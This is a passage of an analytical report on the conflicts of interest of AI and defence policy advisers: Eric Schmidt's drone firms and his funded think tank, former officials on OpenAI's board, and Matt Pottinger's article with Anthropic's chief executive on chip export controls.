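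The company was therefore public knowledge seven months before the essay with Milley, and an editor could have found it with a quick search. Schmidt did not deny it. *Ex-Google CEO’s White Stork develops AI-powered attack drones for Ukraine* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes a Stanford talk in which he discussed plans to mass-produce the drones.

The business has had several names, so a reader who searches for one could easily miss the others. Its American arm is now Perennial Autonomy, which Schmidt launched as Project Eagle, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems traces the company to White Stork. Schmidt also heads Swift Beat, which makes drones for Ukraine and belongs to an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine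 and Eric Schmidt’s Swift Beat to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems*. It is unclear how Swift Beat and Perennial are connected.

Ukraine was the first big customer. In July 2025 Schmidt signed an agreement to supply it with "hundreds of thousands" of drones that year and more in 2026, according to Trimble's *Ukraine Partners With Eric Schmidt To Mass-Produce Drones*. The Decoder's *Ex-Google boss Schmidt signs a deal* added that Ukraine would get them at cost. This counts in Schmidt's favour, because a man interested only in profit would have charged more. But the war also gave his products a combat record, which has commercial value. When the Pentagon later awarded Perennial a large contract, DroneXL (2026) stressed that all three products involved had already been proven in combat.

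Perennial's best-known product is Merops, a truck-mounted system that launches small drones to destroy incoming ones. The U.S. Army says its European command urgently requested a cheap defence after hostile drone activity on NATO's eastern flank. An Army team watched live demonstrations of Merops and judged it suitable. The war with Iran in 2026 raised demand because Iran was attacking with Shahed drones, the type Merops had been shooting down in Ukraine.

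In April 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors at roughly $15,000 each, DefenseScoop reported. That comes to about $195 million. In May, a Pentagon task force gave Perennial a three-year contract for Merops and two other drones with a ceiling of $500 million, according to *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026). As with Rebellion's Air Force award, the ceiling does not show what the Pentagon will spend, and Perennial would not tell DefenseScoop how many units it expected the contract to produce. Unlike Rebellion, Perennial was the only company the task force named, and the Army had already bought its interceptors in bulk.

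In the autumn, Perennial came first in the long-range category of a Pentagon competition for cheap attack drones, and the department ordered 8,000 of them, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. By mid-October Merops had become an Army "program of record", meaning it had an established place in the service's plans and budget. Newdick (2026), in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*, reported that this took 142 days. In 2024 Schmidt and Milley had complained about ten-year procurement cycles, and Schmidt's own company has become a prominent example of the faster procurement they wanted.

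### What Schmidt told readers about the drones

Schmidt's early articles on drones may have disclosed less than his essay with Milley. According to *Eric Schmidt’s Secret White Stork Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*, Best of AI's summary of the Forbes investigation, he praised attack drones in opinion pieces without mentioning White Stork. The summary appears to be machine-written, so this claim needs checking against the opinion pieces.

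Schmidt's later disclosures are easier to verify. He returned to the subject in Foreign Affairs with *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt, 2025), which he wrote with Greg Grant of the Center for a New American Security. Transcend Media Service says Schmidt helps to fund the center. Schmidt also gave an interview to Noema in 2026, and Gardels's introduction to it, in *AI & Drones*, briefly describes Schmidt's drone ventures.

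| Text | Schmidt's drone business at the time | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Essay with Milley, August 2024 | Founder of White Stork, which was testing attack drones in Ukraine | He was "a longtime investor in defense technology companies" |
| *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, August 2025 | Sole beneficiary of Swift Beat's parent company, a month after its agreement with Ukraine | He was also an investor in companies "supplying drones to Ukraine" |
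| Noema interview, 2026 | Founder of Perennial, which had sold thousands of interceptors to the US Army | He had developed drones for Ukraine through White Stork and Swift Beat |

Each disclosure was fuller than the one before, but the business had grown in the meantime. The most striking case is the Noema interview, in which Schmidt said that American doctrine still favoured expensive weapons and that the country should build "cheaper, abundant systems". The introduction linked him only to drones for Ukraine, although the US Army was by then a customer of the business, which an American reader would have wanted to know when judging his advice on American spending.

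In 2024 Schmidt and Milley wrote that the United States must keep AI weapons under human command. In the interview, Schmidt predicted that people would supervise drones without necessarily approving each shot, because jamming cuts the link to the operator and a drone that cannot act alone becomes useless. The two statements are compatible, since a commander can set a weapon's task without approving every shot. He also presented part of this as a warning, comparing it to the spread of poison gas in the First World War. Still, Perennial advertises its drones' "precise, autonomous engagement", so his products would sell well in the future he described.

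As with Rebellion, Schmidt seems to have formed his views on drones before he invested. He said in the interview that his trips to Ukraine had changed his mind about almost everything he thought he knew about how wars are fought. He met Ukrainian officials in 2022 and started the company in 2023. The company may well have made him more confident in those views.

There is also little sign that his writing won Perennial its orders. Neros, a start-up founded by competitive drone racers in 2023, received a larger order than Perennial in the same competition, for 14,000 drones. The Pentagon used test rankings to decide how many drones to buy from each company. According to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts failed because their drones contained Chinese parts. The winners, according to the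 headline, included companies backed by Schmidt and by the Trump family, so political connections may have helped in ways the rankings would not show.

Schmidt's essays more likely helped persuade officials to buy cheap drones from start-ups at all, which benefited Neros as much as Perennial. The wars in Ukraine and Iran would probably have pushed the Pentagon toward such purchases without him.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project and its AGI memo

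Schmidt's own articles concentrated on drones, but an organisation he funds, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), was lobbying for a national AGI programme. He set it up after the AI commission closed, and hired the commission's director, Ylli Bajraktari, to run it. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, is also among its leaders. Schmidt modelled SCSP on a project that Kissinger ran in the 1950s with Rockefeller family money, according to Transcend Media Service.

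Besides publishing reports, the SCSP brings officials and companies together. In *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, Goldman (2025) described the SCSP's annual exhibition in Washington, where military leaders discussed drone attacks and procurement experts talked about speeding up Pentagon purchases. She thought the event "served up" Schmidt's view of the world.

In January 2025, as a new administration took office, the Special Competitive Studies Project published a memo on how to win the "AGI competition" with China. *Memos to the President* warns that China is better organised than the United States, has two state-backed institutes openly working on AGI, and generates about twice as much electricity. The memo treats AGI as a series of levels and predicts that the next level will arrive in 2025. Its two sources for this forecast are an article by Bajraktari and a blog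 post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has an obvious interest in people believing the forecast.

The SCSP asked for several "Manhattan-like programs" at once, after the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The requests included:

- an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general;
- a six-month steering committee of technologists and scientists, reporting directly to the president;
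- new funding vehicles to "completely support" the programmes, and an infrastructure bank to make loans and buy equity in AGI projects;
- strict export controls on AGI source code, hardware designs and training data;
- options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turn against the United States.

The memo describes the plan as affordable but gives no total cost. It does not mention Schmidt or his investments, even though it names Google as a leading AI model developer and cloud provider. Public money for data centres would probably bring business to Google. The SCSP also proposed mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI developers, which would cost the same companies money, though much less than the programmes might bring in.

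In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The SCSP went further in one respect, wanting several such programmes to run in parallel.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the case against a crash programme

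Two months after the SCSP's memo, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argued against the idea. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it describes two threats. A sudden advance by one country could upset the balance of power and lead to war, and the spread of AI skilled at hacking and virology could let terrorists and other rogue actors cause a catastrophe.

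*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues against racing to build superintelligence because of how rivals would respond. A state that controlled superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly on power", as Hendrycks put it in a post about the paper. It might, for example, develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless. The paper argues that other states would sabotage the leading project before that happened, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An American crash programme would therefore invite an attack, and Hendrycks called it "ill-advised". He gave a simpler reason in an interview with Lawfare, saying that the United States could not assume it would have a substantial lead.

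*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly paper, treats this kind of deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down. It also raises serious objections. Deterrence could lead to military escalation, and it would probably only delay AI progress. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, a state could enforce the arrangement only by threatening missile strikes.

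*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends deterrence, keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen national economies and militaries. It describes AI-enabled weapons as essential. Its opposition to a race to superintelligence is therefore not a call for the government to buy less AI.

Two of the three authors had a stake in that last recommendation. Schmidt owned drone companies, and Wang ran Scale AI, which Transcend Media Service describes as a military AI company. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, is a non-profit that gets most of its money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, according to the same article. It announced the paper in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* and introduced the authors by their job titles, with Schmidt as "former Google CEO" and Wang as chief executive of Scale AI. The titles showed Wang's business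 interest in AI but not Schmidt's ownership of drone companies.

### Whether opposing a crash programme cost Schmidt anything

On its face, the argument goes against Schmidt's and Wang's financial interests. A Manhattan Project for AGI would need enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Alphabet and Scale AI would have been well placed to sell. If deterrence worked as intended, it would also slow the most advanced research at Google, whose parent company was the source of Schmidt's fortune.

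But a state programme could hurt private AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that if the government centralised AGI development, it might use the Defense Production Act to take over so much computing power that no private company could train a frontier model, though she noted that lawyers disagree about whether this would be feasible. An investor in private AI might reasonably prefer ordinary government contracts to a programme that could end with the state running the laboratories.

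Schmidt also had less to lose than someone invested only in frontier AI. His drones rely on AI that can recognise and follow a target, a task that requires nothing close to superintelligence. In a 2025 essay for The New York Times with Selina Xu, he warned against a fixation on AGI. That advice could lower the value of companies whose investors are betting on AGI, including Alphabet to some extent, but it suits someone who sells practical uses of AI. Both texts are therefore weak statements against interest. They would be stronger if he had also argued for spending less on military AI.

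The SCSP's memo is harder to explain by financial interests alone. If Schmidt's investments had dictated his views, it would be odd for him to fund a call for several Manhattan Projects in January and sign a paper against one in March. The two positions overlap, since the SCSP also wanted the ability to sabotage hostile AGI systems, and it asked for programmes to acquire AGI, while the paper mainly opposed a race to superintelligence. But the SCSP wanted American "domination" of AGI, which is very close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought would provoke an attack.

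Differences between the authors are probably a better explanation. Bajraktari and his staff had been arguing for a national AI effort since their time at the commission, while Hendrycks kept defending the argument against a race in his own post and interviews. Schmidt seems to have been willing to support both positions. In October 2025 Hendrycks signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Schmidt did not sign it, nor did Wang, who had by then moved to Meta to develop superintelligence.

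## Former officials on OpenAI's board: Paul Nakasone and Will Hurd

Paul Nakasone and Will Hurd both joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whereas most of Schmidt's ties were investments. As directors, they could vote on the company's decisions and had legal duties to it. Nakasone, a retired Army general, joined in June 2024 and was still a director in October 2026. Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, served from 2021 to 2023 and published an essay on governing AGI after he left.

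### Why OpenAI appointed Nakasone

From 2018 to February 2024, Nakasone ran both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. OpenAI appointed him to its board four months later. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) stressed the need to protect its training supercomputers, customers' data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A foreign government that stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it. The company also wanted his help working out how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks on institutions such as hospitals and banks, a service it might sell.

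Nakasone joined a board whose predecessor had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and lost its seats when he returned days later, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). He also joined a new Safety and Security Committee, which replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit. One of them, Jan Leike, was among the former employees who accused the company of putting speed before safety, as Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* noted. Nakasone's expertise did not really address that complaint, because protecting a model from theft is different from making sure it behaves safely.

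At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2026 it had the final say on whether OpenAI released a new model, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). *Paul Nakasone*, Broadband Breakfast's page of its coverage of him, describes a committee of four whose chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay launches.

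### What a director owes the company

Directors owe their organisation a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they vote, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests before their own when they act for it. They must also keep its secrets. Advisers usually have no vote, owe only the duties in their contract, and may work for a competitor if the contract allows it.

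OpenAI's structure complicates the duty of loyalty because a non-profit board controls the business. Directors of a non-profit owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The business was to become a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a social purpose. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* reported the company's assurance that the non-profit's board alone would appoint the corporation's directors. An OpenAI director could therefore support a costly regulation and reasonably argue that it served the mission.

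Directors can also criticise the company in public. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the non-profit board and the safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Nakasone has been much warmer about the company in his interviews, though his duty of loyalty does not require him to promote it. His duty of confidentiality probably limits what he can say more than his duty of loyalty does. If he learned that OpenAI's defences against Chinese spies were poor, he could not simply make that public.

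Nakasone's documented tie to OpenAI is his board seat, and it is not clear what he earns from it, if anything. OpenAI did not mention pay or equity in its announcement, and neither did the Associated Press or Axios. In 2023 OpenAI said on its website that its independent directors held no equity, but that was before he joined and before the company restructured.

### Surveillance and biased advice are separate worries

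The best-known criticism of the appointment came from Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 and has lived in exile in Russia since. He told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes him calling the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Snowden said there was "only one reason" to choose a former NSA director and left readers to infer spying.

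Snowden gave no evidence that Nakasone had passed users' data to the NSA or meant to, though the fear is understandable because people tell ChatGPT a great deal about themselves. American law already lets the government compel companies to hand over some communications, whoever sits on their boards. A former NSA director might make OpenAI more willing to cooperate with the agency, or he might be good at spotting requests that go too far.

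Nakasone's public advice could be biased even if OpenAI never gave the NSA anything. A director of an AI company might exaggerate threats that its products could counter, or play down dangers that its products create. Snowden's accusation is irrelevant to this kind of bias. The only way to check for it is to compare what Nakasone has said since June 2024 with his earlier views.

Nakasone's supporters say AI labs need people who have spent years fighting state hackers. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that Nakasone was a "huge get" for OpenAI and that nobody in the security community was more respected. He also praised Nakasone's "very realistic eye" on China. These are good reasons to have him on the board, but they would apply equally well if he never spoke publicly about AI policy.

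### OpenAI's defence business

OpenAI was already working with the US military on cybersecurity when it appointed Nakasone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI appoints former NSA director to board of directors as cybersecurity expert*. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI tools for combat and administration. In November 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, to advise on national security.

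Nothing in these sources links Nakasone to any of the deals. The cooling-off rule barred him from representing OpenAI before his former agency until early 2025. Defence contracts on this scale are also small for a company that takes in billions of dollars a year. OpenAI probably has more to gain from a government that sees American AI companies as a national asset and regulates them accordingly. Nakasone's public remarks tend to encourage that view.

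### What Nakasone has said about AI and China

Nakasone has given many talks and interviews since joining the board, but he appears to have written little and has said almost nothing about AGI. When OpenAI appointed him, he said he looked forward to helping make AGI "safe and beneficial to people around the world". His other remarks are mostly about AI in general and its use in cyberattacks and cyberdefence.

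Nakasone made his clearest case for American leadership in AI in an interview with The Record, *Nakasone on exploding pagers, life after the NSA*, recorded a week before the 2024 presidential election. He called AI the most disruptive technology of the present and near future and said the United States had to stay ahead in it. He warned that if the country fell to second place, its adversaries would use AI to monitor Americans and develop cyber weapons. He thought the country could deal with job losses and autonomous weapons "as long as we're the leader". This argument frames AI as a race, and its claim about jobs is weak because leading in AI would not by itself protect anyone's job and might bring the losses sooner.

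Nakasone said that he already wanted to preserve America's lead in innovation when he left government, and that OpenAI "just happened to be the vehicle". His concern about foreign rivals in AI clearly predates his seat on the board, which gives his account some support. In September 2023, almost nine months before OpenAI appointed him, the NSA set up an AI security centre under his leadership, with China and Russia in mind (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). OpenAI may have wanted him partly because he held such views.

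Nakasone's advice overlapped most directly with OpenAI's interests when he briefed congressional staff in late 2024. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt experts discuss the future of AI at congressional briefing* (2024), he called for a federal AI strategy and described the problems with a patchwork of state regulations. A single federal law would spare OpenAI the expense of complying with many state laws, and would save it even more if the federal law were weak. Many people with no stake in AI also dislike the patchwork, and Nakasone wanted the strategy to address ethics and displaced workers too. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Congress responded with money for education, though more spending on digital education would do little for OpenAI directly.

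Nakasone became less alarmed about some threats after leaving office. When he left the NSA, he was worried about Chinese meddling in American elections and about deepfakes, according to The Washington Times (2024). In October 2024 he told reporters that both were "nonissues" to him. He also said that adversaries' use of ChatGPT was having no impact.

Nakasone dismissed Chinese election meddling two weeks before a presidential election, which someone trying to frighten the public about China would hardly have done. But it suits OpenAI if people believe that deepfakes are harmless and that foreign governments are having no success with ChatGPT. Nakasone may well have been right, and as a director he had access to better information than most people, but OpenAI held that information and outsiders could not check it.

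He was gloomier about cybersecurity in general. In the interview before the election, he said that Russian hackers were "not as good as us". But in a February 2025 speech, he said the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*. The statements are compatible, because the first was about the hackers' skill and the second was largely about America's failure to secure its own networks. In the same speech, he raised the possibility of an AI agent that could move through a network, evade its defences and choose its own targets. He also wanted more offensive operations against foreign hackers, but he had already favoured constant contact with cyber enemies when he ran Cyber Command.

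By 2026 Nakasone was urging defenders to act quickly. In March he called for them to improve code and defences continuously instead of reacting occasionally to attacks, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. In October he described a "defender's window", a period in which adversaries had not yet made full use of AI against critical infrastructure (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Less than six weeks earlier, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies had called for a "global surge" in AI-powered cyberdefence and warned of a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

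Nakasone may have picked up the phrase from OpenAI or another signatory, or it may have become common in the industry. The argument favours companies that sell AI for cyberdefence, because it gives customers a reason to buy before the window closes. It also rests on a modest view of the threat. Nakasone said in both 2024 and 2026 that America's adversaries had not yet made much use of AI, which someone trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to say.

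Otto linked the phrase "defender's window" to a Washington Post opinion piece on how government could work with private companies on AI and cybersecurity. The piece appeared five days before the talk, but Otto did not say who wrote it. If Nakasone wrote it, it is the most useful text for judging this case, because an opinion piece sets out a considered argument and usually has a note identifying its author.

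Broadband Breakfast's page on Nakasone includes a report that four NSA directors wanted more precise chip export controls, arguing that some chips pose a greater risk to national security than others. He was presumably one of the four. More precise controls could mean selling more chips to China, which would help chipmakers and possibly OpenAI's Chinese rivals, or they could mean tighter limits on the most advanced chips. The summary is too short to show which he had in mind.

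### How journalists and hosts identified him

Readers learned about Nakasone's seat on the board more often than they learned about Schmidt's investments.

| Occasion | Source | Was the OpenAI seat mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks to reporters, October 2024 | The Washington Times | Yes |
| Podcast interview, autumn 2024 | The Record | Yes, and the interviewer asked why he had joined |
| Briefing for congressional staff, late 2024 | Vanderbilt University | No, only his government and university posts |
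| Cybersecurity conference, February 2025 | CyberScoop | Yes |
| Cybersecurity conference, October 2026 | Otto | Yes, halfway through, next to his remarks on AI and defence |

The exception was the briefing for staff who help write AI law. Vanderbilt knew about Nakasone's OpenAI board seat, which it had announced five months earlier in *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). The seat was public knowledge, and Nakasone may have told the staff about it. But the university's account of the briefing left it out, so anyone who relied on that account would have taken him for an academic and retired general with no stake in the outcome.

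He may have other ties. In the interview before the election, he said he was taking his cybersecurity experience to "a number of different companies", without naming them. He added that he would consider returning to government if the president asked, though probably not right away.

### Will Hurd's essay on governing AGI

Hurd joined the board in May 2021, a few months after leaving Congress, because OpenAI wanted expertise in public policy (OpenAI, 2021). He left in 2023, when he ran for the Republican presidential nomination. In *I was on the board of OpenAI*, an early 2024 Politico Magazine article about his time there, Hurd (2024) defined AGI as AI that can apply its intelligence to a wide range of problems, including ones it was not trained for, and that is "indistinguishable from human cognition". He thought it could help with climate change and medicine, but that if nobody controlled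 it, the consequences could be as severe and irreversible as those of nuclear war.

Hurd's alarm began with a briefing on the system that became GPT-4. He wrote that he had been "freaked out" in the same way by only one other briefing in more than two decades of national security work, according to The Hill's *Hurd says he was freaked out by briefing while on OpenAI board*. Few outsiders could have seen the system so early, so his board seat gave him knowledge he could not easily have got elsewhere.

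Sumability's *Hurd Calls for Guardrails on AI Development Amid OpenAI Turmoil* lists his main requests. It appears to be a machine-written summary, so the details need checking against the essay, although The Hill confirms that he called for guardrails on AGI. According to the summary, he wanted:

- developers of powerful AI to obtain a permit through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, before releasing it;
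- courts and regulators to apply existing laws to AI;
- developers to pay the people whose work they use to train their models.

Of the essay's proposals, paying creators would have cost OpenAI the most. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles a month before the essay appeared, and a general duty to pay creators could have affected much of the company's training data. A permit system would have burdened OpenAI less. It might have delayed new models, but a large laboratory can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up, and Altman had himself asked Congress in 2023 to license powerful AI. Applying existing laws would have affected OpenAI little unless it was already breaking them.

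Parts of the essay were favorable to OpenAI. Hurd wrote that the board had taken the dangers of AGI "very seriously", and he made the company's product sound more important by calling GPT-4 a first step towards AGI. But he also argued that AI was too powerful to leave to a few Silicon Valley companies, according to Politico's *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI*. His call for creators to be paid is a fairly strong statement against interest, though it would be stronger if he had still been a director. Readers were unlikely to miss his connection to OpenAI because it was in Politico's headline.

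Hurd later became chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries, a defence start-up that makes radar. The company's chief strategy officer spoke alongside a co-founder of Anthropic on a 2025 panel on AI and national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Hurd took the job after writing the essay, so it is unlikely to have influenced his proposals for AGI, but it gives him a direct interest in any advice he now offers on military procurement.

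## Matt Pottinger's article with Anthropic's chief executive

In January 2025, Matt Pottinger wrote a newspaper article with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Pottinger has no known post at a frontier laboratory. He was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to January 2021. He went on to chair the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, and to run a consultancy that sells research on China to investors.

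### The forecast and the case for chip controls

*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* appeared in the Wall Street Journal two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House and was aimed at his incoming officials. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be more intelligent than Nobel laureates in most scientific and engineering fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and finish tasks that take people months or years, such as designing weapons or curing diseases. They did not use the term AGI, but such AI would meet most definitions of it.

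They also framed AI as a race, arguing that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades because gains in AI would probably build on one another. If America failed to lead, China could overtake it economically and militarily.

Amodei and Pottinger's main proposal was to tighten export controls. Developers need large numbers of high-end chips to train advanced models, and American companies design the best ones, so a ban on selling them to China should slow Chinese AI. They cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had called the embargo his main obstacle, as evidence that the existing ban was working. But they warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still buy the chips. They wanted data centres in those countries to get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised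 not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track chip exports and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners.

Critics of the controls say that the affected countries will buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's best chips were much worse than Nvidia's. They also said that there was no notable cluster of Huawei's chips outside China, which suggested that Huawei could barely meet demand at home.

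Their claim about hardware has held up better than their claim that the controls were slowing Chinese AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the same paper puts American models just "several months" or more ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic blames this on loopholes in the controls and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. That may be right, but it makes the case for controls hard to disprove, because supporters can say the controls are working if Chinese laboratories fall behind and need tightening if they keep up. Counting the chips that Chinese laboratories have would be a better test.

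Amodei and Pottinger also called for faster construction of data centres, fewer regulations that slow it, and wider use of AI in the federal government, all of which could help Anthropic. But they wanted the government to assess the national security threats that AI systems pose, which could bring the company more scrutiny.

### What each author lent the other

Amodei knew what his company's unreleased models could do and how quickly they were improving. Pottinger could not have made the 2027 forecast on his own authority.

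Pottinger, a China specialist, had worked in the first Trump White House, and he and Amodei wrote the article to persuade the second. They pointed out that the chip controls had begun in Trump's first term. If Amodei had written it alone, it would have looked like a company asking the government to hold back its competitors. With Pottinger as co-author, the proposal was also advice from someone who had worked for the president.

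The article's author note gave Amodei's position and described what Anthropic makes, so readers could at least see the larger commercial interest. It listed Pottinger's FDD post and his time in government but left out his consultancy.

### Who gains from chip controls

When the United States stops selling advanced chips to China, Chinese laboratories can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers. American laboratories then face weaker Chinese competition, and may also find chips easier to buy if chips are scarce and some would otherwise have gone to China.

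Nvidia loses the Chinese sales. When supply is short, it can sell some of those chips elsewhere, but it still loses customers in a very large market and gives Huawei a chance to win them.

| Party | Likely gain from tighter controls | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and other US laboratories | Weaker Chinese rivals, and perhaps more chips to buy | Little, unless lower sales slow the development of new chips |
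| Nvidia | Healthier American customers | Sales in China and in other countries the rules cover |
| Huawei | A home market with less competition from Nvidia | Chipmaking equipment, where the controls cover that too |
| US government | A weaker Chinese military, if the controls work | Any share of the proceeds from licensed sales, and some influence if China learns to do without American chips |

A rule that makes Anthropic richer could also keep useful chips away from the Chinese military, so Anthropic's interest in the controls doesn't make them bad policy. But Anthropic's support for the controls and Nvidia's opposition to them are weak evidence of whether the policy is good, because both companies have money at stake.

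Anthropic also argues for the controls on safety grounds. In its 2026 paper, it warned that if Chinese laboratories were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures. It wanted policies that would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Someone with no money in AI could make the same argument, although the lead would also be worth a great deal to Anthropic.

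### Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia

Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly about the controls in the spring of 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit chip exports worldwide, was due to take effect on 15 May. Anthropic called for strict controls and better enforcement, and said in a blog post that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them with live lobsters. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reported that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic answered that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

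Nvidia had just as much at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the American chip industry was already being pushed out of China. He said the new rule would force it to retreat from the rest of the world as well, and that Huawei was stepping in. Like Anthropic, he presented a policy that would benefit his company as the one that would keep America ahead.

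Six months later, in November 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy large amounts of computing power from Microsoft and to use Nvidia's latest chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025). Axios noted that such deals had raised concerns because the money is circular, with the investor funding a company that then buys the investor's products.

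Amodei became blunter in opposing chip sales to China, which is evidence against the idea that investors' money decides what AI executives say. In January 2026, as the US government prepared to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, he called such sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

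The statement went against the interests of Nvidia, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, so it is fairly good evidence that Nvidia's money had not changed Amodei's view. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's position is disinterested, because the company still stood to gain from weaker Chinese rivals. Controls that protect Anthropic now also protect Nvidia's investment, but the Chinese market is probably worth much more to Nvidia.

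### Garnaut Global

Pottinger's own business is Garnaut Global, which interprets Chinese politics for paying clients. John Garnaut, a former journalist who had advised Australia's prime minister on China, founded it in 2019. Pottinger joined as chief executive in early 2021, weeks after he resigned from the White House over the attack on the Capitol. The fullest public account of the firm is *The China Whisperer* (2024), The Wire China's profile of Garnaut. *Matt Pottinger*, a later biography from the 21st Century China Center written after July 2024, also lists him as chief executive.

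By spring 2024 the firm had about 20 staff and more than 60 clients, most of them hedge funds and asset managers. Clients pay a retainer, but Garnaut would not tell The Wire China how much, and the firm does not publish a client list. He said the firm was doing more and more work for multinational companies, "particularly technology companies" in the magazine's words.

There is no known evidence that Anthropic has paid Pottinger or Garnaut Global. Co-writing an article does not show that it did, since people often write together because they agree. The same is true of the article Pottinger wrote in December 2025 with Ben Buchanan, who has advised Anthropic. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because Garnaut Global does not name its clients. An outsider cannot tell whether its technology clients include an AI laboratory that wants tighter controls, a chipmaker that wants looser ones,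 or neither.

The firm's interest in any particular policy is hard to determine. It sells an understanding of both governments, so it can earn money whether Washington tightens the controls or relaxes them. It also hasn't built its reputation on alarm. Its best-known success was a forecast of good news for holders of Chinese shares. In November 2022, it told clients that China was about to abandon its zero-Covid policy, a month before the government announced the change.

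A more realistic concern is that Pottinger advises investors on where American policy is going while also trying to change it. Jason Bedford, a former analyst at the hedge fund Bridgewater, once asked him what it meant when the government publicly threatened a Chinese company with sanctions. Some investors would take that as a reason to bet against the shares. Pottinger told him that officials who give such warnings usually want the company to change its behaviour and would rather not impose sanctions. That kind of judgement is worth paying for, and worth more if the adviser still has influence in Washington. The Wire China reported no case in which he had shaped his public advice to suit a client.

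### Pottinger's record in office

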